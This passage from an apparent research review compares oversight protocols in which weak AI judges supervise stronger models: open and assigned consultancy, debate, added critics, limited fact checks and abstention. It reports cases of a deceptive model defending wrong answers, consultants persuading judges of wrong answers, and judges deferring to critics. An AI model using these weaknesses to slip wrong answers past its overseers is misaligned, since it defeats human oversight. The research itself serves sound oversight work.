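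Roger also describes cases in which open consultancy beats debate. Suppose arguments for correct answers are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reaction to any single argument is mostly noise. If the averages are 0.1 for correct answers and −0.1 for incorrect ones, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a judge that compares one argument from each side picks the correct answer only about 56% of the time. In open consultancy, a model trained on many questions learns that correct answers earn more reward on average, so it always picks them. This assumes that the noise in the two arguments is independent, that the model cannot predict it, and that putting the arguments side by side does not change how convincing they are.

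Long calculations are a second case. A consultant assigned an answer has little reason to work through the problem honestly, since half the time the result would undermine its case. A consultant allowed to choose its answer at the end can do the calculation first and then defend the result.

Khan disputed the premise that c<sub>c</sub> is usually larger than c<sub>i</sub>. A non-expert who hears one argument at a time may find a proof that the square root of 3 is rational as convincing as a proof that it is irrational. In debate, the judge compares the two proofs, and each debater can attack the other's proof, so an argument's persuasiveness depends on the protocol. Khan expected the problem to grow with the gap in expertise between model and judge.

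Roger agreed that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate for very capable models, but thought that only experiments could show when and on which tasks. The two also agreed on what happens when the wrong answer is at least as easy to defend as the right one. A deceptive model that chooses its side can then give the wrong answer every time, while one with an assigned side would be wrong only half the time. Roger responded that nobody should consult a model on such a question. This advice helps little when answers cannot be verified, because the developer usually cannot tell which questions are like this.

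As evidence, Roger cited experiments by Khan and colleagues in which consultants persuaded the judge more often when arguing for the correct answer, even after the researchers had made them more persuasive. Roger estimated a 70% chance that open consultants trained by reinforcement learning would beat both debate and assigned consultancy on the story questions. Khan and colleagues had not used reinforcement learning and only selected the best of several arguments.

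### When the consultant believes the wrong answer

Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran the first large comparison of open and assigned sides. They hid a source article from the judge in three of their nine tasks. Five others used text questions that the judge and consultant could both see in full, and one used college questions with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the consultant and both debaters. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and, for comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the questions with images.

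When sides were assigned, judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every type of task. Debate had less of an advantage over having the judge answer the question alone. It helped most judges when they could not see the article, but the gain was small or absent when judge and debaters had the same information. Reducing the rounds from three to one made no significant difference. Asking judges to reason in writing before the verdict tended to make them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a weak judge's own reasoning leads it to disregard better reasoning from the consultant.

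For the open version, the researchers reused existing arguments. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly and kept only the consultancies in which it had happened to argue for the answer it gave. In debates, they likewise called the debater whose assigned side matched the model's own answer the "protagonist".

Gemini's own answer was correct on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. A judge that always agreed with the consultant would have had the same accuracies, and the actual judges came close to this. They were about equally convinced by right and wrong answers, so their accuracy was high when the consultant was right and low when it was wrong.

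Judges followed the protagonist less often in open debate than in consultancy. They were much more accurate when the protagonist was wrong and slightly less accurate when it was right. Overall accuracy did not always reflect this improvement, because the protagonist was rarely wrong. On questions with a hidden article, judges were more accurate under open consultancy than under open debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well under both, and the weaker judges did better under consultancy.

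Suppose the consultant is right 84% of the time, and the judge accepts 95% of right answers (TPR 0.95) but rejects only 10% of wrong ones (TNR 0.10). The judge's accuracy is 81.4%. If adding an opponent changes the TPR to 0.85 and the TNR to 0.40, accuracy falls to 77.8%, even though J (TPR + TNR − 1) rises from 0.05 to 0.25. A developer who compared only accuracies would choose the protocol without an opponent, in which the judge accepts 90% of wrong answers.

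Kenton and colleagues first published lower accuracies for open consultancy. Roger noticed that some weak judges were doing worse than they would have by always trusting the consultant, and the researchers then found an error in their code. It had used the weak judge's answers instead of the consultant's to determine which side the consultant had chosen. In the revised results, from July 2024, weak judges were about as accurate as Gemini answering directly, as one would expect if they nearly always agreed with Gemini.

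The design makes it unlikely that these results come from judges deferring to a strong model with a good record. All the verdicts came from the assigned runs, in which the consultant argued for each answer equally often, so the judges had no reason to treat the side it argued as the answer it would have chosen.

Mistakes shared by the judge and the consultant are harder to rule out. Judges accepted wrong answers more often in the open version than in the assigned one, but accepted correct answers about equally often. The arguments came from the same runs, so the difference comes from which questions were kept. The open version keeps a wrong answer only if Gemini got the question wrong by itself, and Kenton and colleagues suggest that such questions are harder than average. When the judge and consultant can both see a hard question, a weaker judge may already favor the same wrong answer before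 reading any argument. Separating this from persuasion would require the judge's verdicts on the same questions without the argument.

### The dispute over the baseline

Most debate experiments up to 2024 compared debate with assigned consultancy, which Kenton and colleagues themselves considered a weak baseline. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue more sharply in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that a win for debate over assigned consultancy shows only that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. No sensible developer would tell a model to defend wrong answers on half of all questions and then rely on the verdicts.

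A researcher who had worked on the original consultancy experiments answered a similar objection in the discussion of Roger's proposal, saying that assigned consultancy was meant to measure how much information a judge gets from a protocol, not to be a practical way to answer questions. For that measurement, the judge should start with as little information as possible. If a consultant picks its own side and is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it without supervising anything, and a better protocol can't score much higher. The researcher accepted open consultancy as a useful comparison, but thought it should be compared with a debate in which the model also chooses the answer it defends.

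Michael and colleagues also intended consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, so the 50% rate is not an estimate of how often a real model would be wrong.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues do not think open consultancy solves the problem, because its results depend on how honest current models happen to be. They illustrate this with a protocol they call OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose its side on school mathematics problems, it chose correctly more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore beat most protocols on accuracy while providing no oversight.

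They propose to measure the model's incentive instead. Their agent score difference is the reward a model would earn by arguing for the correct answer minus the reward it would earn by arguing for the wrong one:

ASD = log p<sub>correct</sub> − log p<sub>wrong</sub>

Here p<sub>correct</sub> is the probability the judge gives to the correct answer after hearing an argument for it, and p<sub>wrong</sub> is the probability it gives to the wrong answer after hearing an argument for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is 0.29. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the ASD is 0. Like J, the ASD does not increase with blind agreement, and it does not depend on how often the model chooses the correct side. It also allows a fair comparison with a judge that hears no argument. If such a judge gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 and the wrong one 0.3, its ASD is log 0.7 − log 0.3, or 0.85. This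 is higher than the 0.29 in the first example, so hearing an argument can easily lower the ASD.

That happened in their own experiment, which used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and Claude and DeepSeek models as the agents. Some agents had a calculator that the judge lacked. They scored the results with a version of ASD based on squared errors. Debate outperformed every other protocol. A single argument with no questions from the judge did not beat the judge's unaided opinion, and consultancy, in which the judge could ask questions, did worse than both. The judge also gave consultants in general unusually high scores. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that the exchange itself makes the judge easier to manipulate.

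This seems to contradict Khan and colleagues, who found that further rounds made wrong consultants less persuasive. The tasks may explain the difference. A judge who has not read the story depends on the consultant for evidence, so its questions can bring out passages it would otherwise not see. A judge given a school mathematics problem already has all the information it needs and can often solve the problem alone. Talking to a consultant then adds little information and gives a wrong consultant more chances to talk the judge out of a correct answer. The experiment is also small, with one judge, and the judge could often have verified the answers itself.

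Both measures assume that a model told to defend a wrong answer argues as well as one that has learned to deceive or that sincerely believes the answer. Results from the GPT-4 consultants in the study by Michael and colleagues suggest that this assumption can be badly wrong. Open consultancy avoids it because the model chooses which answer to defend, even when that answer is wrong. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a 2026 account of experiments on programming and logic puzzles, compares debate with open consultancy.

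## Adding an independent critic

Elasky and colleagues add a critic to open consultancy. The critic is a second copy of the stronger model and can agree with the proposer. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 open debates, the second debater always had to disagree.

Elasky and colleagues summarize two earlier studies, by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024), in which people received critiques written by a model. The critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and in model-written code, although some critiques described problems that did not exist. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models write better critiques but produce answers that are harder to critique.

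In the first results with AI judges, which Elasky and Nakasako reported in February 2026, debate made judges less accurate than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and more accurate in only one. The worst result came from programming tasks. The judge, GPT-5-nano, accepted 30% of the wrong programs when it saw only the programs, 39% when each of two proposers also defended its own, and 90% when the two proposers debated each other. When both programs were wrong, the judge apparently concluded that one of them had to be right. Elasky and colleagues later blamed the 90% figure on ambiguous specifications and faulty tests, and chose cleaner tasks for their May 2026 paper.

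### Five pairings and four formats

The programming tasks were 976 competition problems from CodeContests+, where hidden test cases decide whether a program is correct. The logic tasks were the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of grids and must then produce one output grid exactly. The judge always saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. The four formats differed in what else it saw:

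- answer alone: nothing else
- consultancy: two speeches by the proposer defending the answer
- critic's opening: the critic's verdict on the answer, with its reasons
- full debate: the critic's opening, followed by two speeches from each side

The table gives the share of tasks that each model solves unaided and the judge's macro-F1 under consultancy and full debate.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Tasks | Proposer solves | Judge solves | Consultancy | Full debate | Change in points |
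|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 0.766 | 0.906 | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 0.615 | 0.773 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 0.777 | 0.791 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.2 |

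The three large gains are statistically significant. The experiment could not reliably detect gains below about three points for gpt-oss or five points for the smaller Qwen pairing, so smaller gains remain possible in both cases.

Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. As a share of all answers, false acceptances fell by 7.3 points for the larger Qwen pairing, 9.2 for Opus 4.5 and 10.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, while false rejections fell by less than two points in each. The drop is much larger as a share of wrong answers. Gemini still accepted 22% of wrong grids under debate, down from about 49% under consultancy, and Opus still accepted 47%, down from 70%.

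### Why Opus 4.5 moved differently

Besides consultancy, another possible starting point is to show the judge the answer alone. In that setting, Opus 4.5 rejects too many correct grids, while the other two judges that improved accept too many incorrect ones. The published counts give the following rates.

| What Opus 4.5 sees | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
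| Answer alone | 35% | 40% | 0.25 |
| Consultancy | 4% | 70% | 0.26 |
| Critic's opening | 1% | 49% | 0.50 |
| Full debate | 1% | 47% | 0.52 |

Opus 4.5 solves fewer than three in ten of these puzzles. When it judges an answer without seeing a defense, it sometimes makes the re-solving error that Zhou and colleagues described. The proposer's defense corrects this error by showing the judge the right rule, but a defense of a wrong rule is also persuasive. Under consultancy, Opus 4.5 accepted far more correct answers and far more incorrect ones, and its J hardly changed.

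The critic's opening also made this judge more accepting. Opus 4.5 accepted 33 points more of the correct grids and 8 points more of the wrong ones than when it saw only the answer. Qwen3.5-35B, which was already too lenient, accepted 2 points more of the correct programs and 35 points fewer of the wrong ones. A critic can therefore make a judge either more or less accepting, and a developer who measured only the acceptance rate would draw opposite conclusions from these two judges.

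### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a gain from adding a critic. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarizing them.

They measured checking by having Claude Opus review samples of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the program on an input. The table shows these checking rates beside the macro-F1 of the critic's own verdicts, calculated from the published counts.

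| Judge | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1, answer alone | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.72 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

The critic was 12 to 20 points better than the judge in the three pairings that improved. In the other two, the smaller Qwen critic and judge were about equally good, but the gpt-oss critic was six points worse than its judge. It agreed with 53% of the wrong programs, while the judge on its own accepted 40%. Elasky and colleagues describe the critic and judge as about equally good in both of these pairings.

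The gpt-oss judge's checking rate also fell, from 67–82% in the two formats without a critic to 16–31% in the two with one. Elasky and colleagues conclude that this judge treated the critic's opinion as testimony. But its macro-F1 stayed between 0.77 and 0.79 in all four formats, so checking less did not measurably reduce its performance.

Both conditions hold in three pairings and both fail in two, so the experiment cannot show whether each is needed. In principle, a judge could benefit from a weaker critic if the two made different mistakes. The checking rates are also rough. For the programming judges, each rests on 51 to 89 verdicts and is uncertain by 10 to 13 points, though a fall from 82% to 16% is too large for sampling error to explain. No person verified the reviewer's labels, and the reviewer comes from the same model family as Opus 4.5, which got the highest rates.

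A more familiar measure, the gap between a critic's accuracy at checking answers and at solving the tasks itself, did not predict which pairings would improve. All five critics were more accurate at checking (76% to 91%) than at solving (60% to 74%), but such a gap shows only that the critic does better than blind agreement.

A weak critic may still help a model that revises its own work. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a model that solved 40% of the 60 problems from two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, wrote critiques for a model that solved 71.67%. After revising, the stronger model solved 75%, a gain of two problems.

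### Extra consultants, a simpler prompt and a larger judge

Debate gives the judge more text than consultancy and uses more computing power, which might explain the gains. To test this, Elasky and colleagues used two consultants, each of which wrote and defended its own program. The judge's macro-F1 rose by 2.1 points in the larger Qwen pairing, which was not significant, and fell by a significant 5.6 points in the smaller one. Adding a second consultant therefore did not replace the critic, at least on programming. Elasky and colleagues have not run this test on the puzzles.

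The wording of the judge's prompt mattered more. The original prompt included instructions to trace an example, treat the proposer's defense as biased, find a concrete failing input before rejecting a program, and lean toward "correct" when in doubt. Removing these four instructions raised macro-F1 for Qwen3.5-35B from 0.692 to 0.774 under consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.847 under debate. The benefit of debate shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3, and the researchers treat the smaller figure as the more reliable estimate.

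They suspect that the skeptical instructions had led the judge to reject correct programs, and they found cases of this. In one debate, the proposer and critic both rightly considered a program correct, but the judge rejected it over a bug that a line of the code explicitly prevents. Such cases cannot account for the change under consultancy, where the judge had been falsely rejecting only 3.5% of all answers. Eliminating those rejections would have raised its macro-F1 only to about 0.73, so the judge must also have accepted fewer wrong programs after the change. Two of the deleted instructions, the demand for a failing input and the advice to lean toward "correct", push a judge toward acceptance, so part of the agreement bias in the original experiment may have come from the prompt.

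For gpt-oss-20B, the simpler prompt lowered macro-F1 in every format. Some of that loss came from formatting, since about 13% of the model's debate verdicts became unreadable.

A larger judge reduced the benefit of debate further. With Qwen3.5-122B as judge, proposer and critic, consultancy scored 0.805 and debate 0.837 under the original prompt. Under the simpler prompt, debate's gain fell to 1.9 points and was no longer significant. Debate scored between 0.833 and 0.847 in all four combinations of prompt and judge, and almost all the variation came from consultancy.

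### One debate from start to finish

Elasky and colleagues print three debates in full. In the first, the problem gives n and s and asks for a tree with n vertices whose subtree sizes add up to s. The root's subtree contains all n vertices, and each of the other n − 1 subtrees contains at least one, so the sum is at least 2n − 1. The proposer's program answered "No" only when s was below n or above n(n + 1)/2. Given n = 3 and s = 3, it would print a tree whose sizes add up to 5 instead of answering "No".

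When Qwen3.5-35B was given only the program, it traced the three examples from the problem statement and one easy case with two vertices. All four worked, and it accepted the program.

In the debate, the critic traced five inputs. One was n = 2 and s = 2, for which no tree exists, because the only tree with two vertices has a sum of 3. The critic wrongly counted the program's "Yes" as the right output and officially agreed with the proposer. While preparing its first speech, it worked out the bound of 2n − 1 and found that the program might fail on this input. The rules did not let it change sides, so it argued that the program was correct.

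The judge then tried n = 3 and s = 3, traced the program to a tree with a sum of 5, and rejected it with a stated confidence of 0.95. It marked the critic wrong as well.

The critic's official verdict was wrong and its finished speech defended the program, although Elasky and colleagues present this as a critic giving the judge a claim to check. The judge may have found the bug alone, or it may have read the critic's private reasoning, which the saved transcript prints as part of the speech. The proposer had probably read that reasoning, because its next speech dismisses n = 2 and s = 2 as an extreme edge case.

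The other published success, a grid puzzle judged by Opus 4.5, follows the same pattern. The critic noticed that the proposer had copied the input grid into the output twice, decided that this proved nothing, and agreed with the wrong answer. The judge returned to the point, found that the input appeared only once in every training example, and rejected the grid. A judge that copied the critic's verdict would have been wrong in both debates. Seeing the critic's reasoning, including an objection the critic had dropped, helped the judge.

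The third debate, their example of a judge ignoring a valid objection, does not fit that description well. The task is to find the fewest grid points that seal off a disc of radius n. The gpt-oss critic was right to reject the program, but its objection was that code the proposer had not written failed at n = 0. The real program handles n = 0 separately, as the judge pointed out. None of the models raised the actual flaw, which is that the program rounds n up to a power of two, so for a radius of 4 it prints 16 when the answer is 20. The judge tested the program only on inputs from the problem statement and on others whose expected answers it took from the proposer's own formula.

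Judges often adopt the proposer's assumptions. On the puzzles, the reviewer found that in 89% to 100% of false acceptances, the judge had checked the answer against the proposer's own rule. On programming tasks, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B mostly restated the proposer's claims.

### Deferring to the critic

A judge that stops agreeing with the proposer may have started agreeing with the critic instead. *When does debate help a weak judge?* tests this by measuring the judge's recall separately for cases where the critic was right and cases where it was wrong.

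| Proposer and judge | Judge's recall when critic is right | Judge's recall when critic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

The post concludes that judges are probably just accepting the critic's view, even though their prompt told them to verify the answer. This doesn't fit well with the paper, which says the larger Qwen judge checks almost every time. The drop in recall is also largest for that judge, at 0.41, and smaller for the two that are said to defer. However, the post warns against comparing the rows, because a better critic makes fewer errors and makes them on harder questions.

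A judge that copied the critic's every verdict would score 1 when the critic was right and 0 when it was wrong. All three judges were right in about half of the cases where the critic was wrong, so none of them simply copied it. The gpt-oss judge also kept a macro-F1 of 0.79 in debate, although its critic scored only 0.73.

The drop does not prove that the judge is deferring to the critic, either. Critics tend to be wrong on hard questions, which the judge would often get wrong on its own. The proposer, critic and judge also come from one model family, so they may share blind spots. The missing comparison is the judge's recall on the same questions when it sees only the answer. If that recall were already near 0.5 on the questions the critic gets wrong, the critic would have done no harm there, but if it were 0.8, the judge would be giving up correct verdicts to follow the critic.

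The difference matters because the critic is a copy of the model being supervised. If the weak judge mostly repeats the critic's verdict, the developer is relying on the strong model to report its own mistakes, and a developer who trusted that model could let it do the judging. In these experiments the critics were usually honest but lenient. Opus 4.6 as critic agreed with about half of the wrong grids, roughly the share that Opus 4.5 accepted in debate.

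A judge that follows the critic can also reject correct answers. On the puzzles, critics objected to a correct answer in fewer than 2% of all cases, but on programming tasks the figure ranged from 3.0% to 10.7%. In one such case, the critic traced a correct program, left out a step that updates a counter, and reported the wrong output. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false trace of a program is easy to make plausible to a judge that cannot run the code, whereas a false rule for a puzzle has to fit several worked examples.

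### Mathematics, and the choice of baseline

In June 2026, the researchers added olympiad-style mathematics problems for three of the pairings. The table gives the judge's macro-F1.

| Proposer and judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
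| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy clearly in the first two pairings, by 15.5 and 6.4 points. The 3.4-point gain in the third is small, and the matching gain in balanced accuracy was not significant. Together with the programming tasks and puzzles, that makes clear gains in five of eight pairings and none in three. (The text of *When does debate help a weak judge?* also counts five of eight but then refers to "the other two".)

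On mathematics, though, consultancy is a poor baseline because it lowered every judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 11 points compared with the answer alone. The gpt-oss judge did no better with a full debate (0.746) than with no arguments (0.750), and Qwen3-4B did worse with debate. The gpt-oss judge's gain over consultancy therefore only undoes the harm done by the proposer's defense. Compared with the answer alone, debate has a sizable advantage in four pairings, namely the larger Qwen pairing on mathematics (about 5 points) and the three that improved in the original experiment (15 to 19 points). The answer alone is the relevant baseline for a developer who had no plan to show the judge a one-sided defense.

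In the version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* from before June, the researchers left mathematics out because models in pilot debates often reached the right final answer through nonsensical steps, even on newly released problems. If a critic points out a flawed step and the judge rejects the correct answer because of it, the result counts as a false rejection even though the criticism was valid. The researchers expected grading against a rubric, which scores individual steps, to be a better test.

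### What rebuttals add

The critic's opening accounted for nearly all of debate's benefit. In the three pairings that improved in the original experiment, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. On one puzzle, leaving out those speeches cut the cost of the debate and verdict from about $0.49 to $0.13 with the Gemini models and from about $1.55 to $0.76 with Opus.

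The rules may have left the speeches little to add. The critic's opening already contained its traces and reasons, and neither side could concede afterwards. In the tree debate, the ban on conceding kept the critic from reporting the bug it had found. For the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, the speeches changed 104 verdicts on programming tasks from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way, but the judge made about as many errors as before.

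Using a different method, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found rebuttals more useful. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer, and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The researchers then favored the answers that a weaker judge rated most highly and measured how often those were correct. On a set of programming problems, choosing answers by the judge's rating alone lowered accuracy because the judge overrated some wrong programs. Adding a critic prevented this drop, and adding the proposer's rebuttal raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of grid puzzles, but made results worse on proofs in Lean.

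Weaker critiques may explain part of the difference. Arcadia Alignment turned off the model's private reasoning to save money, and its critics often listed several false flaws before reaching a real one, which gives a rebuttal more to correct. Elasky and colleagues let their critics reason before taking a position.

### A debate or a scaffolded grader?

In the discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, another debate researcher objected that this protocol "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with a helper attached. In debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it, one side wins only if the other loses, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors. Debate's promise for supervising stronger models rests on that conflict. A critic that can agree with the proposer and share the win has less reason to look for errors. The researcher thought work on supervision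 should test the adversarial version.

The authors agreed that their protocol is collaborative. They chose it for a fair comparison with open consultancy, since neither format forces a model to defend an answer it considers wrong. They plan to train models under both versions, and they described rewards that might keep models honest in the collaborative one. When proposer and critic disagree, the one who is right gains and the other loses. When they agree, neither gains, and both lose if the answer is wrong.

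These rewards favor skepticism. Suppose that all gains and losses have size 1, and that the critic puts the chance of a "wrong" verdict at q. The expected reward is −q for agreeing and q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, for disagreeing. Disagreeing therefore has the higher expected reward whenever q is above 1/3, so the critic would object to some answers it considers probably correct. That would offset some of the leniency seen in critics so far, but it would also produce more false objections. The authors have not yet trained a model this way.

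Arcadia Alignment provides some evidence on whether a critic has to be adversarial. The researchers tried an ordinary critique, and also tried favoring the critiques that most lowered the judge's opinion of the answer, as a critic trained to win would learn to do. Favoring those critiques did not measurably change the accuracy of the chosen answers on any of the three kinds of task, though the experiment had so few questions that it could have missed a small effect. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a more adversarial critic might matter only once a proposer has learned to get wrong answers past an ordinary one.

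## Partial checking, abstaining and panels of judges

A developer can also change how the judge works, with or without a critic. The judge can check a few of the claims behind an answer, decline to rule when it is unsure, or vote with other judges.

### Checking a few facts

An experiment posted online in April 2026 gave a judge a limited number of fact checks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, and the researcher prepared 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B had the description and debated the two answers for three rounds. The judge, either a third copy or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, saw only the debate. Before ruling, it could ask an "oracle", another copy of the 70B model, whether the description supported a statement, and the oracle could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

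The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest debater won. Each figure covers 318 debates, except the one for 20 queries, which covers 39.

| Judge | No queries | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries | 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

When the dishonest debater wins, the judge makes both errors, accepting a wrong answer and rejecting the correct one. Neither error became rarer with one, two or five queries. The 70B judge was already right 98% of the time without queries, so queries could hardly have helped it. The 8B judge had much more room to improve but did worse with them.

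The researcher read the debates that a judge got right without queries and wrong with them, and found two causes. In about 60% of the 70B judge's cases, the judge asked about a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle said it was false. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text mentions the payment but not a dispute, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed" instead of "no". In about 80% of the 8B judge's cases, the judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and took the "yes" as support for the wrong answer.

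The researcher suspects that the first problem comes from the oracle's design and has little bearing on debate itself. The 8B judge also filled its context window when it tried to ask many questions. The 0% figure is only weak evidence that plentiful checking helps, since a judge with a 1.9% error rate would have almost a 50% chance of making no errors in 39 debates.

A judge that allowed for the oracle's mistakes would lose less accuracy. Suppose the judge assigns a 98% probability to a debater being honest, and the oracle answers "no" to 20% of an honest debater's claims and 90% of a dishonest one's. A single "no" has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, and should lower that probability only to 92%.

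*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reports a similar problem with a faulty record. AI reviewers checked answers that cited clauses of a document, using a registry that listed whether each clause was still in force. When the registry wrongly listed a current clause as replaced, one model rejected all nine correct answers, compared with six when it had no registry. Another rejected eight, compared with four. The test covered only three clauses.

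Accurate evidence mainly reduces false rejections. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges assessed 1,100 claims with and without the source document. They wrongly flagged 43% of supported claims without the document and 15% with it. But a judge that only looks for contradictions will miss false claims about things the source never mentions. In *JuryProbe* (2026), a panel with the reference text accepted all 300 correct claims. It also accepted 42 of 300 corrupted ones, because the reference didn't mention the false additions and so didn't contradict them.

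### Checking one alleged error

The judges in the fictional-worlds experiment had to decide what to check. In the theory set out in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), one debater writes out a computation step by step, and the opponent decides what the judge checks by pointing to an alleged error. The judge inspects only that place.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a practical version for mathematical proofs. One model searches the whole solution, and smaller and smaller parts of it, for possible errors. A second step, the validator, takes the problem, the solution and one alleged error, and checks whether the error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The system rejects a solution if the validator confirms at least one error.

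Judging one alleged error was easier than judging a whole solution. On research-level problems, gpt-oss-120b ranked a random serious case above a random harmless one 90% of the time when it judged single errors, and 68% of the time when it judged whole solutions.

The method aims to reduce false acceptances while capping false rejections. With the cap at 5%, it raised the TNR over that of repeated votes by the same model, from 38% to 70% on Putnam competition problems and from 36% to 58% on the research-level problems. If one solution in 20 is valid, experts checking the accepted solutions to the research-level problems would read 9.4 for each valid one they find, down from 13.8. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose thresholds that met the cap on the test problems. When they allowed no false rejections on the Putnam problems, the system could not reject anything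 until they had trained the validator.

### Declining to rule

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) lets a judge search the web or abstain. The judge first reads the question and answer and rules from memory. If the probabilities it assigns to "true" and "false" show enough confidence, its verdict stands. Otherwise the system searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. If the judge is still not confident enough, it gives no verdict and leaves the case for a person.

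Each of the two attempts has its own threshold for "confident enough". The researchers set both thresholds using cases with known answers, so that the error rate among decided cases should stay below a chosen target with 95% confidence. If the judge decides 500 of these cases and gets 80 wrong, its observed error rate is 16%, and the upper confidence limit is about 19%. The thresholds would therefore meet a 20% target but not an 18% one.

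The table shows how many cases Qwen3-8B decided when judging its own answers with a 20% error target. Each question set had 2,000 questions, half of which were used to set the thresholds.

| Question set | From memory | Search prompt without results | With search | With search, stricter thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 83% | 100% | 93% |
| PopQA | 3% | not reported | 100% | 100% |
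| Natural Questions | 7% | not reported | 82% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 57% | 74% | 30% |

Search made the judge much more accurate on some questions, raising its accuracy on PopQA from 44% to 88%. In one case, the larger Qwen3-14B called it a "well-documented fact" that Steve Carell voiced a character in *SpongeBob SquarePants*. It rejected the answer after receiving search results that listed Johnny Depp instead.

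On HotpotQA, the search prompt raised the judge's decision rate from 5% to 57% even with no search results in it. The new prompt changed how confident the judge was, and the evidence added only another 17 points. Badshah and colleagues, however, attribute the extra decisions to the evidence.

Coverage fell when the proposer was stronger. When Qwen3-8B judged answers by Llama 3.1 70B, it decided only 47% of cases on both Natural Questions and HotpotQA, even with search. With a 5% error target, it decided almost no cases on those two datasets or on PopQA.

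### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee limits the combined rate of false acceptances and false rejections, so if a proposer is right 95% of the time, a judge that accepts everything would meet a 10% error target without abstaining. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) instead limits the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and counts a target as meaningful only if it is below the proposer's error rate.

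The share of correct answers that a judge rejects needs a separate limit. *E-valuator* (2025) points out that even perfectly calibrated probabilities don't provide one. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are correct. The judge gives 9,000 answers a 0.5% chance of being correct, and 45 of them are. It gives the other 1,000 a 5.5% chance, and 55 of them are. Rejecting only answers with a chance below 1% would still discard 45 of the 100 correct answers.

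The proof by Badshah and colleagues also depends on several assumptions:

- The labeled cases and the new ones come independently from the same source. A change of task, proposer or judge requires new labels.
- The labels are right. Here a small language model produced them by comparing each answer with a reference.
- Search results stay about as useful as they were when the researchers set the thresholds. A repeat of the searches three months later returned many different pages, but average error rates stayed below their targets.
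- The thresholds are fixed in advance. In the main experiments, the researchers instead tried many pairs and kept the one that decided the most cases.

Correcting for that search over pairs (last column of the table) lowers coverage on Natural Questions from 82% to 5%. Badshah and colleagues consider this correction far too strict, since neighboring thresholds select nearly the same cases, and they report that average error rates stayed within the target without it. But the guarantee limits how often any single calibration can fail, and an average over many calibrations does not test that.

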